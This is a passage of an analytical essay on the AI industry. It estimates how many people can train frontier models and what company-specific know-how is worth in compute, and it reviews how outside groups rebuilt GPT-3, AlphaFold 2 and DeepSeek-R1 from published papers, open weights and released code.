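Assumptions about people who leave change the total by about a fifth, while the size of the core team changes it by a factor of almost 17. The number of developers also matters a great deal. Like the size of the core team, it depends on a definition, in this case how close to the frontier a company must be to count.

With ten developers and the other assumptions unchanged, dividing a published figure by 11 gives the core team size per developer that would produce it. Luan's 150 people correspond to a core of about 14 at each developer, close to the ten best players in the sports comparison. Luan's two groups together, about 650 people, correspond to a core of 59. Rao's couple of hundred corresponds to 18, "under 1,000" to up to 91, and the 2,000 in Fortune to about 180. None of these is an absurd size for a core team, so much of the apparent disagreement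 about how many experts the world has is about who counts as core.

### Checking the inputs

Ten is a reasonable count of developers if it includes companies somewhat behind the leaders. When asked which companies set the pay for AI talent, Rao named OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft. Adding the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba makes ten. Not all of them build frontier models. Luan's interviewer, for example, pointed out that Amazon's Nova was not in the same class as the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

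Contributor lists give some idea of the size of a core team, but the estimate depends heavily on which contributors are counted. If each of ten developers had a core as large as K2-Horizon's 77 core contributors, the formula would give about 850 people. Using only K2-Horizon's 13 pretraining specialists would give about 140, and using only its two leaders would give 22. These estimates, all from one list, span nearly the whole range that Reuters heard.

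The evidence about frontier developers is less direct. David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, said in June 2025 that Meta and other companies were deliberately limiting their AI research teams to 50 people, according to TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's David Cahn* (2025). Ten such teams would total 500 people. Two sources told Reuters that the startup founded in early 2025 by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, soon had about 60 people. But OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took hundreds. Among Chinese developers, Huang said DeepSeek and Moonshot had succeeded with fairly small AI teams, but did not say how small.

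These figures make a core of 30 to 150 people plausible for a typical developer, which gives a total of very roughly 300 to 1,700 across developers. A core of 500 is plausible only if it includes everyone who did substantial work on the model. Luan, like Lambert, expected the decision-making group to stay small, because every choice about a model affects the other choices. The number of pairs who may need to talk to each other rises from 45 in a group of ten to 4,950 in a group of a hundred.

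Company headcounts are a much worse guide than contributor lists. Amazon formed its AGI organisation by moving around 8,000 people from the team behind its Alexa voice assistant, a former senior employee told Wayt in *How Amazon Built a Key AI Team*. It later added several dozen people from Adept. The organisation was about seven times the size of the worldwide total in the example, but the people moved into it did not learn how to train a frontier model by being reorganised.

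Contributor lists overcount for a similar reason, but by less. They include people who wrote evaluations, prepared one type of data or kept the cluster running, few of whom could direct a training run. Adding up lists from several companies also counts some people twice, because a researcher who changes employer can appear on both companies' lists.

But the lists also leave people out. Some developers publish none, and a list for one model may omit former employees who helped build the previous one, or people outside the company who invented the methods it uses. A count of researchers, such as the one put to Rao in December 2024, can miss engineers whose skills are just as rare. Rao said that enlarging a model takes infrastructure talent more than AI talent. His example was a former colleague whom he considered perhaps the world's best programmer of AI chips, and he said that every answer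 from an OpenAI model now runs through that person's code.

The assumed departure rate of 15 per cent a year may be too low. Meta's original LLaMA paper, published in February 2023, had 14 authors, and 11 of them had left the company by 2025, according to The Blaze. That is a loss of roughly 40 to 54 per cent a year, depending on when in 2025 they were counted. But a group of 14 is too small to represent the industry, and this one drew attention because so many had left. Even if half of all core staff left every year, the estimate would rise only to about 1,330.

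It is harder to check where people go when they leave. Several LLaMA authors went to Mistral AI, a French developer, and Murati recruited 20 people from OpenAI before announcing her company. Whether such people have left the group of developers being counted depends on whether that group includes their new company. If it does, they belong to its core team, and the number of developers rises by one.

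Employment contracts give some evidence of how fast knowledge goes out of date. Google DeepMind reportedly holds some researchers to non-compete clauses of six to 12 months, during which they receive their normal salaries without working (Fortune, 2025). A company would be unlikely to pay for this unless it expected their knowledge to lose much of its value in that time. This only loosely supports the assumption that knowledge loses half its value in a year, because DeepMind may also use the clauses to discourage people from leaving.

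### How long the shortage might last

Luan found it odd that so few people knew how to build frontier models when it took so little time to learn. He said some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier and reached the frontier by working very hard on the right problems with the right colleagues. He added that newcomers from physics or quantitative finance, and even people who had only done undergraduate research, could make a large difference quickly. If he is right, the shortage is of experience and should ease as more people gain it.

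Luan's remark shows that some people can learn quickly, but not how many of those who try will succeed. Rao expected the number of people able to build and manage infrastructure to grow, but compared finding a top researcher to finding LeBron James, the basketball star. On that view, the number of top researchers is limited by talent, which a few more years of practice will not supply. Altman's estimate of tens or hundreds of thousands of capable people suggests that talent is less scarce.

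Companies have found useful recruits outside the field. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks AI talent, told Reuters that Anthropic had been hiring theoretical physicists and that other developers had hired people from quantum computing. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said his team included extraordinarily talented mathematicians who would not have entered AI without its recent progress. These examples suggest that many more people are worth training than have been trained so far, though they don't show whether such recruits can go on to lead a training run.

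Newcomers also need somewhere to learn. Luan's newcomers became experts by working alongside experienced people, and the best-funded projects have a limited number of places. In the example of ten developers with 100 core staff each, 50 people a year leave for jobs outside the group, so the core teams need only 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. If each core team grew by 20 per cent in a year, the group would take in about 250. Even if learning the work takes only three or four years, the supply of experts could therefore stay small unless existing developers expand their core teams or new developers appear.

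Luan expected the field to grow, but thought the number of people with a real say at the best-funded projects would stay somewhat limited. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 set off the current hiring boom, so researchers who entered the field in 2023 are only now reaching the three or four years that Luan described. Mealha's May 2026 estimate of a "few hundred" is too loosely defined to show whether these newer researchers have enlarged the pool.

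## How much company-specific know-how is worth in computing power

One way to value an experienced team's know-how is to estimate its compute factor, which is how many times as much compute a team without that know-how would need to get the same result. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that if the leading American companies could protect their algorithmic secrets, those secrets could easily be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. By comparison, he thought US export controls on chips raised Chinese developers' compute costs perhaps threefold.

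Aschenbrenner extrapolated from his estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year. At that pace, a two-year lead would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 10, and a four-year lead by about 100. He expected American companies to be years ahead if nothing leaked, but he did not claim that such a gap already existed. Companies had published most of their methods until a couple of years earlier, and he expected the gap to open now that they had stopped.

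### Separating know-how from compute

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), the MIT researchers Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from knowledge that only its developer has. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, corrected for lucky guesses. They estimated training compute with a standard approximation, which multiplies a model's parameters by its training tokens and then by six.

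Most of the models are open ones from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and many are variants of one another. 770 of the entries come from just 211 base models. Developers of large closed models rarely publish the necessary numbers, so the researchers used an outside website's estimates for those models.

They then fitted this equation:

ln[*y*/(1 − *y*)] = *β*₀ + *β* log₁₀ *C* + *δ* + *ν* + *ε*

Here *y* is the corrected score as a fraction of 1, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. A score cannot go above 100 per cent, but its log-odds can keep rising by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. *β*₀ is a constant, *C* is compute, and *β* is the gain in log-odds from ten times more compute. The term *δ* is the same for all models released in one of three periods, so it represents progress shared by the whole field. The term *ν*, the "secret sauce", is the same for all models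 from one developer. The term *ε* covers anything else that made a particular model better or worse than expected.

The fitted value of *β* is 0.789, so ten times more compute multiplies the odds by e^0.789, or 2.2. That would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent, and a score of 80 per cent to about 90 per cent.

The same number converts any other effect into a compute factor. Microsoft's developer effect is 1.407. To gain that much from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by a factor *M*, where 0.789 × log₁₀ *M* = 1.407, so log₁₀ *M* is 1.78 and *M* is about 60. One of the small developers that serve as the baseline would therefore have needed about 60 times Microsoft's compute to get the same score.

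By this conversion, shared progress cut the compute a developer needed for the same result by a factor of 7.5 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5 times a year, close to Aschenbrenner's 3.2. The agreement is weaker than it looks, though, because the estimates put the entire gain between the first and second periods, with none after that. Among the ten major developers alone, the factor is only about 2.2, which can't be distinguished statistically from no progress.

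### How far ahead the leaders were

To see what improved frontier performance, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 per cent, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Estimated compute rose about 5,000-fold, or 3.7 powers of ten, which by itself would add 2.9 (3.7 × 0.789). Shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer added 0.3. GPT-4.5 got less from its compute than was usual for an OpenAI model, which subtracted 1.3. In the researchers' breakdown of each model's score, compute accounted for 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's. They summarise this as 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance.

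The 0.3 for the change of developer corresponds to a compute factor of about 2, far smaller than 5,000. The table gives all ten developer effects as compute factors. The ranges are approximate 95 per cent intervals calculated from the study's standard errors, with *β* held at 0.789.

| Developer | Effect in log-odds | Compute factor against small developers | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
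| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 4.8 | 1 to 23 |
| Google | 0.627 | 6.2 | 2 to 19 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 7.0 | 2 to 22 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 8.7 | 0.2 to 380 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| 01-AI | 1.071 | 23 | 9 to 57 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 60 | 37 to 99 |
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 61 | 41 to 92 |

OpenAI's factor of 10 is relative to small developers, so it doesn't directly support Aschenbrenner, who was comparing American leaders with their Chinese rivals. Dividing OpenAI's factor by each Chinese company's gives it a 4.6-fold advantage over DeepSeek and a 1.5-fold advantage over Alibaba, but puts it behind the startup 01-AI. On these central estimates, no gap of 10 to 100 had opened by March 2025, but the ranges for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too wide to rule one out.

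The answer also depends on which models the regression includes. When Mertens and colleagues reran it on the 61 largest models from the major developers, ten times more compute added only 0.467. With that value, OpenAI's advantage over DeepSeek is still about 4, but its advantage over Alibaba rises to 24. Compute would then account for 1.7 of the 2.5 gained between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, or about two thirds. Sixty-one models are few for so many estimates, so these figures aren't necessarily better than the original ones, but the differences are a reason to distrust precise figures from either regression.

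Errors in the compute estimates also matter. If OpenAI used a tenth of the outside website's compute estimate for GPT-4.5, 0.8 of the gain credited to compute came from something else. But when the researchers repeated their analysis without any of the website's figures, compute remained the main source of progress at the frontier.

Know-how mattered much more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute used to build the smallest model scoring at least 15 per cent fell 50-fold over the period, and company-specific and shared knowledge contributed about equally to the reduction. If small developers are included, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold.

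### What the developer effect measures

Microsoft and Nvidia top the table, six times ahead of OpenAI, though few people would rank them that way at building frontier models. Their position comes from what the developer effect includes. Mertens and colleagues list fine-tuning strategies, good data, engineering and teacher models, which are stronger models whose outputs a developer uses for training. The teacher's own compute does not count towards the new model's total. For example, Nvidia made Minitron 4B, its smallest model to pass the 15 per cent mark, by cutting down a larger model and training what was left to imitate the original. Its compute figure therefore corresponds to only about 100 billion training tokens. Repeating this would require the larger model as well as the method.

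The spread of knowledge biases the estimate in the other direction. If OpenAI finds a technique in January and everyone else has it by December, the benefit appears as shared progress for most of the models in the data, even though the technique was valuable to OpenAI while it was secret. The developer effect is also a single average over two and a half years, so a six-month lead would hardly change it. A low developer effect can therefore mean that a company had few secrets or that it couldn't keep them.

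The equation also has no term for the know-how that large runs require. It treats the 5,000-fold increase in compute as something a developer simply buys. But to train GPT-4.5, OpenAI had to prepare for a year, join several clusters together and track down the torch.sum bug. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) gives experimental grounds for taking this omission seriously. They combined the publicly known model designs and training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collections, trained small models on the combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data had made training 12 times more efficient, while better designs and methods had made it only 3.7 times more efficient.

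Patel and Han think research on model design mattered, mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable by keeping training stable and fitting it into the available memory and bandwidth. An experiment on small models would miss most of that benefit. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about 400 million times less than the study's estimate for GPT-4.5.

Many techniques also become more valuable as runs grow. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves a tenth of the compute or less in a small run but three quarters of it in a run 100,000 times larger. The LessWrong post *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports experiments in which the effects of algorithms from 2012 to 2023 grew with the model's compute. In the equation, a gain that appears only in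 large runs raises *β*, so it looks like a return on compute. The finding that compute explains 88 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a newcomer with the same chips would get 88 per cent of the way.

Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After allowing for compute, release period and the developer's average, Mertens and colleagues found that a major developer's model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. On a test of difficult mathematics, the ratio was 186. Some of this spread comes from specialisation, since a model tuned for mathematics will do better there than expected from its compute, and some must be error in the data. But the spread is far larger than the estimated gap between OpenAI and DeepSeek. If even a modest part of it comes from how well people did the work, recording a company's know-how does not ensure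 that every team uses it well.

### Reinforcement learning and newer recipes

The data end just as training methods were changing. The researchers excluded ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no figures for the compute such models use while answering. When these models were included in the analysis, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor. Developers train reasoning models heavily by reinforcement learning, and the research group Epoch AI links this training to faster progress. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

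This later stage can add a lot to a model's capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes the difference largely to reinforcement learning. The "secret sauce" study therefore hardly covers some of the most valuable know-how of 2024.

This know-how may not have stayed exclusive for long. A recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models over time. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that both speedups came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic mastered about a year later. Others credit Anthropic's speedup to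 AI coding agents that helped its researchers, and the data are sparse. If nostalgebraist is right, the lead on one of the most important recent methods lasted about a year. At Aschenbrenner's pace, that lead is worth about a factor of 3 in computing power.

Pretraining recipes can differ by much more. In September 2026 the startup Magic described a recipe that matched DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with about 50 times less compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) attributes the gain to tens of changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, whose effects multiplied. Magic then trained a better model for about $4 million and calculated that matching it with DeepSeek's recipe would have cost more than $100 million. Its early attempts to scale up had kept failing, and it found that many changes that improved tiny models did not help large ones.

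This is the clearest case of know-how within Aschenbrenner's range, and the company that had it was not one of the large companies he had in mind. Against DeepSeek's model, the factor was 120 on computer science papers but only 21 on mathematics papers. Magic wants to automate coding and AI research, and it chose its training data accordingly. It could compare itself only with open models, because the leading companies do not release their base models. But it cites figures suggesting that Meta's Muse Spark was 3.3 times as efficient as Moonshot's Kimi K2, and that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, was 2.5 times as efficient as K2. By those figures, Moonshot made up most of Meta's lead with one new model.

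### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Outsiders could learn almost nothing about the leading companies' efficiency until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed using this measure to agree on safety limits, and acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

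The measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p* over a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code. *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI staff joking that "a model is its monorepo loss"; the monorepo is the company's central store of code. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, a Chinese news report, gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for models that solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the right token.

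The evaluation organisation METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed proportion of the loss above some unknown minimum, so steady growth in compute should produce ever smaller falls. A steeper fall suggests that OpenAI's compute, its efficiency or both began to grow faster, but the loss alone does not show which.

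The first line is unusually flat, so the figure doesn't mean that know-how is growing seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. The post infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. It also cautions that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison.

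The LessWrong writer gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation for the break in *gw's Shortform*. gw notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ideas and used compute it previously couldn't use. This explanation fits the timing well and requires no sudden change in how fast people or AI systems make discoveries.

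If gw is right, OpenAI knew much more about pretraining in 2025 than its released models showed. At a gain of 3.2 times a year, two years of unused research would be worth a factor of ten in computing power. The "secret sauce" study can measure only the know-how that went into released models, so it would have missed this unused research, but a spy or a departing employee might have taken it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the same danger if companies agreed to cap pretraining but kept doing research. They would accumulate unused advances that could leak or be stolen and speed up other developers.

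Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a developer can do. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. Broad capability indices show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that this may explain the discrepancy. That remains a hypothesis, but a company clearly can't turn a better base model into a better product without know-how from the later stages.

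### How the value ages

The value of a lead depends on how long it lasts and how fast the field moves. The table shows the compute factor at Aschenbrenner's pace and at a hypothetical pace of tenfold a year.

| Efficiency gain per year | Six-month lead | One-year lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |

Aschenbrenner's range is therefore right only if leads are two years or more, or if progress is much faster than he assumed. The evidence up to early 2025 suggests smaller gaps between the best-known developers, probably single-digit multiples of compute, with a large margin of error. OpenAI's loss record makes faster progress in 2026 plausible. If that faster progress continues, even a company that is only months ahead could have know-how worth several times its rivals' compute.

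Faster progress also makes old know-how lose value sooner. If compute efficiency improves 3.2 times a year, an engineer who left a year ago and has learned nothing since knows a recipe that needs 3.2 times the compute of the current one. At ten times a year, it needs ten times as much. The earlier estimate of how many people hold the know-how assumed that a leaver's knowledge loses half its value each year. For recipes, that looks too slow even at the lower pace, though a leaver can keep up with what the field publishes. Skill in diagnosing failed runs probably lasts longer, since an engineer can use it on a model with a new optimizer and new data.

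## Papers, open models and the rebuilding of existing models

An engineer who leaves a frontier company can keep learning from what the field publishes, and so can people who have never worked at one. Until about 2022, developers published most of what they could write down. *Publication decisions for large language models*, Ben Cottier's study of nine GPT-3-type models for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, found that developers almost always disclosed their algorithms and settings, even though this could greatly reduce the compute needed to copy a model.

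The leading companies have since become more guarded. Shawn Wang, who co-hosts a podcast on AI engineering, said in *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024) that outsiders knew less and less about what the big companies were doing and still didn't know the size of GPT-4. But outsiders also learn from open models, released code, training logs, gossip and the news that a method works. Several groups have used these sources to rebuild a leader's model. These projects are the best evidence of what it takes to recover know-how from outside.

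### What each channel passes on

| Channel | What it passes on | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | The model's design, main settings and successful methods | Data mixture, failed tests, reasons for many choices |
| Open weights | A working model to run, inspect and train further | Training data and the steps that produced the model |
| Released code | Exact methods, including small decisions that papers skip | Why the code looks as it does, and how to adapt it to other machines |
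| Training logs and checkpoints | The course of a run, with its faults and restarts | The options that engineers considered and rejected |
| Handbook | The order of work, common mistakes, some failed tests | Faults that appear only in larger runs |
| News that a method works | A reason to try it | Almost everything else |

A single paper can change how much compute and engineering skill it takes to copy a model. In 2022 DeepMind published scaling laws for dividing a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text, and tested them with a model called Chinchilla. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. That took about 3.15 × 10^23 operations by the usual approximation. Cottier calculated that, under DeepMind's laws, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens should reach the same loss with 1.05 × 10^23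 operations, a third as many. A smaller model is also easier to spread across chips, so the copier would need less engineering skill.

Buck and Anders write in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a blog post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that some people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew these laws when DeepMind published them. DeepMind's paper therefore mainly helped everyone else.

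Open weights show a model's size and design, and other developers can train their own models on its answers (distillation). But Wang said that a thief with GPT-4's weights would still need code that matches them, which is sometimes impossible to reconstruct. The thief would also lack OpenAI's experience of managing huge clusters, and some of that experience applied only to the machines Microsoft had built for OpenAI.

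Released code can pass on some of that engineering experience. Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed are free programs for splitting a model among many chips, and several of the groups that tried to match GPT-3 used them. Sid Black, who did most of the work on one group's model, told Cottier that the programs were frustrating and time-consuming to use and extend. Black was still glad to have them, because Megatron-LM was very fast.

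People learn some of what publications leave out through informal talk. Wang named parties in San Francisco as a main route, since people at rival companies often studied or worked together. The programmer George Hotz revealed on Wang's podcast that GPT-4 used a mixture of experts. Other developers can learn from such a leak which design to try, but they still have to make it work. Wang's co-host Alessio Fanelli said this takes experts in algorithms, systems and hardware, and that even someone at OpenAI with a unique idea might lack the other skills needed to use it.

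### The fullest open recipes

The most complete releases of 2025 and 2026 combine several of these channels. Other engineers can use the K2 Team's files to restart K2-Horizon's training from many points and see what changes. Hugging Face's handbook explains how its engineers chose and tested each part of the SmolLM3 recipe.

SmolLM3 also gives a rough idea of how much compute a complete record could save. Tests and debugging used 37 per cent of the project's GPU-hours. A team that repeated the project exactly and trusted every result could skip that part but would still have to do the main run. The possible saving is greater for large developers. Cottier estimated that a project's total compute is typically about three times that of the final run, with a range of two to five, so a complete record could save between half and four fifths of the total.

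Few teams would save that much, because few want an exact copy. A different data mixture, model size or cluster requires new tests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, despite the published work they can draw on.

An open recipe can also depend on somebody else's model. Ai2's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction in tokens as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. A team following the recipe would need access to a suitable teacher model as well as the instructions.

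### The copies of GPT-3

GPT-3 is a useful historical case of rebuilding a model from a description, because OpenAI published its design and settings in May 2020 but kept the weights. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* reports that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months, and that the first published model to deliberately and successfully copy GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, released after 23 months.

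Cottier estimated how many people and how much time and money it took to build GPT-3 and Meta's copy of it. The core teams in the table are the people who appear, from the papers' contributor lists, to have directly built the models and tested their performance. The ranges in brackets are 90 per cent intervals.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |
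| Cost of final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Total compute cost, including tests | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |

Meta needed fewer than half as many people as OpenAI and about an eighth of the money. Cottier attributes most of the fall in the cost of the final run to better chips. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's V100 and cost about the same to rent. Public software and papers also made the engineering easier. The project itself took less than three of the 23 months.

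Gopher followed much faster because DeepMind had started earlier. Geoffrey Irving, a senior Gopher researcher, told Cottier that DeepMind was already scaling up language models when GPT-3 appeared, and that GPT-3 added an organisational push. Google's research division, which then worked separately from DeepMind, had comparable resources but took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3. Cottier thinks it was slower because it paid less attention to scaling, which suggests that news of a success can matter as much as the technical details.

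OpenAI was also further ahead than the seven months suggest. Cottier estimated that it could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, which would put its lead at closer to a year.

The volunteers of EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also set out to copy GPT-3. They stopped at GPT-NeoX-20B, a weaker model with 20 billion parameters. Two people did most of the work, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied the chips. Training used roughly 30 per cent of GPT-3's compute. The group didn't have the chips for a full copy, so it is hard to tell whether more experts would have helped much. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier ranked access to compute as the largest obstacle to copying GPT-3, and the expertise to train large models as the second.

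Money can make up for some missing expertise. Cottier modelled the compute cost of a project in a way that can be written as

cost = *P* × *K* × *D* / *U*.

*P* is what the final run would cost on rented chips working at full theoretical speed, about $0.8 million for GPT-3 in 2022. *K* is the project's total compute divided by the final run's compute, so it rises with every failed attempt. *D* is the fraction of the normal rental price that the team pays, and *U* is the fraction of the chips' full speed that its software achieves.

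A top laboratory might have *K* = 2, *D* = 0.3 and *U* = 0.5, for a total of about $1 million. A less experienced team on rented chips might have *K* = 5, *D* = 0.63 and *U* = 0.3, for a total of about $8.6 million. The laboratory's cheaper chips explain part of the difference. At the same chip price, the less experienced team would still pay about 4.2 times as much, because it runs more tests and uses its chips less efficiently.

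Cottier thought that four people could reach the second set of values if they had a combined two years of full-time work on models with billions of parameters. This judgement is intuitive and applies to a model whose recipe was already public, but it implies that a small group with modest experience could use a few million dollars in place of a good deal of skill.

By August 2022, about ten groups had built a model like GPT-3. Given the savings from DeepMind's scaling laws, Cottier guessed that about 100 more would do so within two years if talent were no barrier, and about 20 after accounting for the shortage of talent. By that guess, the shortage would hold back four out of five groups that could afford the project.

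### AlphaFold 2 and a half-hour talk

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had much less information to work from when it set out to match AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold 2 had won the CASP14 prediction contest by a wide margin in late 2020. DeepMind had outlined the system's main ideas in a 30-minute talk but had given no date for releasing the method.

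Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five things they knew from the contest:

- AlphaFold 2 started from the aligned sequences of related proteins, not from statistics calculated from them.
- It used attention, which can connect parts of the protein that are far apart in the sequence.
- One track of the network handled the sequence and another the distances between amino acids, and the two repeatedly exchanged information.
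- A further component adjusted the positions of the atoms directly, in a way that did not depend on how the protein was turned in space.
- DeepMind trained the whole system together, from the input sequence to the final shape.

The list does not include the exact architecture, the loss functions (the formulas that score errors during training) or DeepMind's training techniques. Baek and colleagues tried many ways of passing information between the parts of the network. They first built a two-track version, which did considerably better than their earlier system. They then created RoseTTAFold by adding a third track for positions in space.

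They also learned things from the rebuilding that DeepMind's talk had not covered. Their chips had too little memory for large proteins, so they trained on pairs of shorter segments totalling 260 amino acids. They found that combining predictions from many such pairs was more accurate than predicting the whole protein at once.

The group released RoseTTAFold in June 2021, about a month before DeepMind published its method. On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold's average score was about 80 per cent, against 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2, according to figures that Epoch AI read off a chart. Baek and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the gap, including their limited hardware and different design choices.

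Epoch AI reports that training RoseTTAFold took four weeks on 64 V100 chips, or about 43,000 GPU-hours. It estimates that the training used 1.4 × 10^21 operations, about half of AlphaFold 2's 3 × 10^21. RoseTTAFold was also less accurate, so it may still have been less efficient.

Minkyung Baek, a postdoctoral researcher, led the work, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *RoseTTAFold* (2021). The paper has 32 authors, but it also covers laboratory studies of particular proteins, so the number who built the network was probably much smaller. Baker's group was already experienced, having finished second in the contest that AlphaFold 2 won. The case shows that a few public hints can take a runner-up most of the way to matching the winner, but it is weaker evidence about groups with less experience.

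### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It had begun work on the method by November 2023, under the name Q*, and kept it secret for about ten months. Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the method. After the release, everyone could see that reinforcement learning on long written reasoning worked, though OpenAI disclosed little about how to do it.

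Several developers had their own reasoning models within months. The best known was DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses that o1 took about ten times as many. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning stage added relatively little compute. Neither figure includes the experiments before the final run.

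Anthropic may have reproduced the basic method even faster. Epoch AI relays a rumour that it took the company about two weeks from the announcement of o1. nostalgebraist, however, suspects that Anthropic mastered large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI. Both could be true, because getting a method to work once is much easier than building the tasks, software and habits needed to use it on the company's best model.

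Others then tried to reproduce R1. DeepSeek had published the weights and described its method, but left out some details of the implementation. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists some of the projects that tried to fill the gaps. Hugging Face's Open-R1 aimed to reproduce the whole process in three stages: fine-tuning on reasoning produced by R1, reinforcement learning without worked examples, and then the two combined. A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tested the reinforcement learning on small models, and TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, was an attempt at a cheap version. The Datawhale community wrote a tutorial in Chinese.

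*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that by May 2025 a number of these projects had reached comparable performance with similar training methods and fully open data. They had also worked out and published details that DeepSeek had omitted, such as how to prepare the training problems. Outsiders then had access to more complete know-how than DeepSeek's own report had given them.

Most of this rebuilding covered only the last part of the process. A project that starts from an open base model does not have to pretrain one, and a project that trains on R1's answers also benefits from the compute DeepSeek used for R1. The speed of these copies is good evidence that the reasoning method was easy to pass on, but not that the same groups could have built R1 from scratch.

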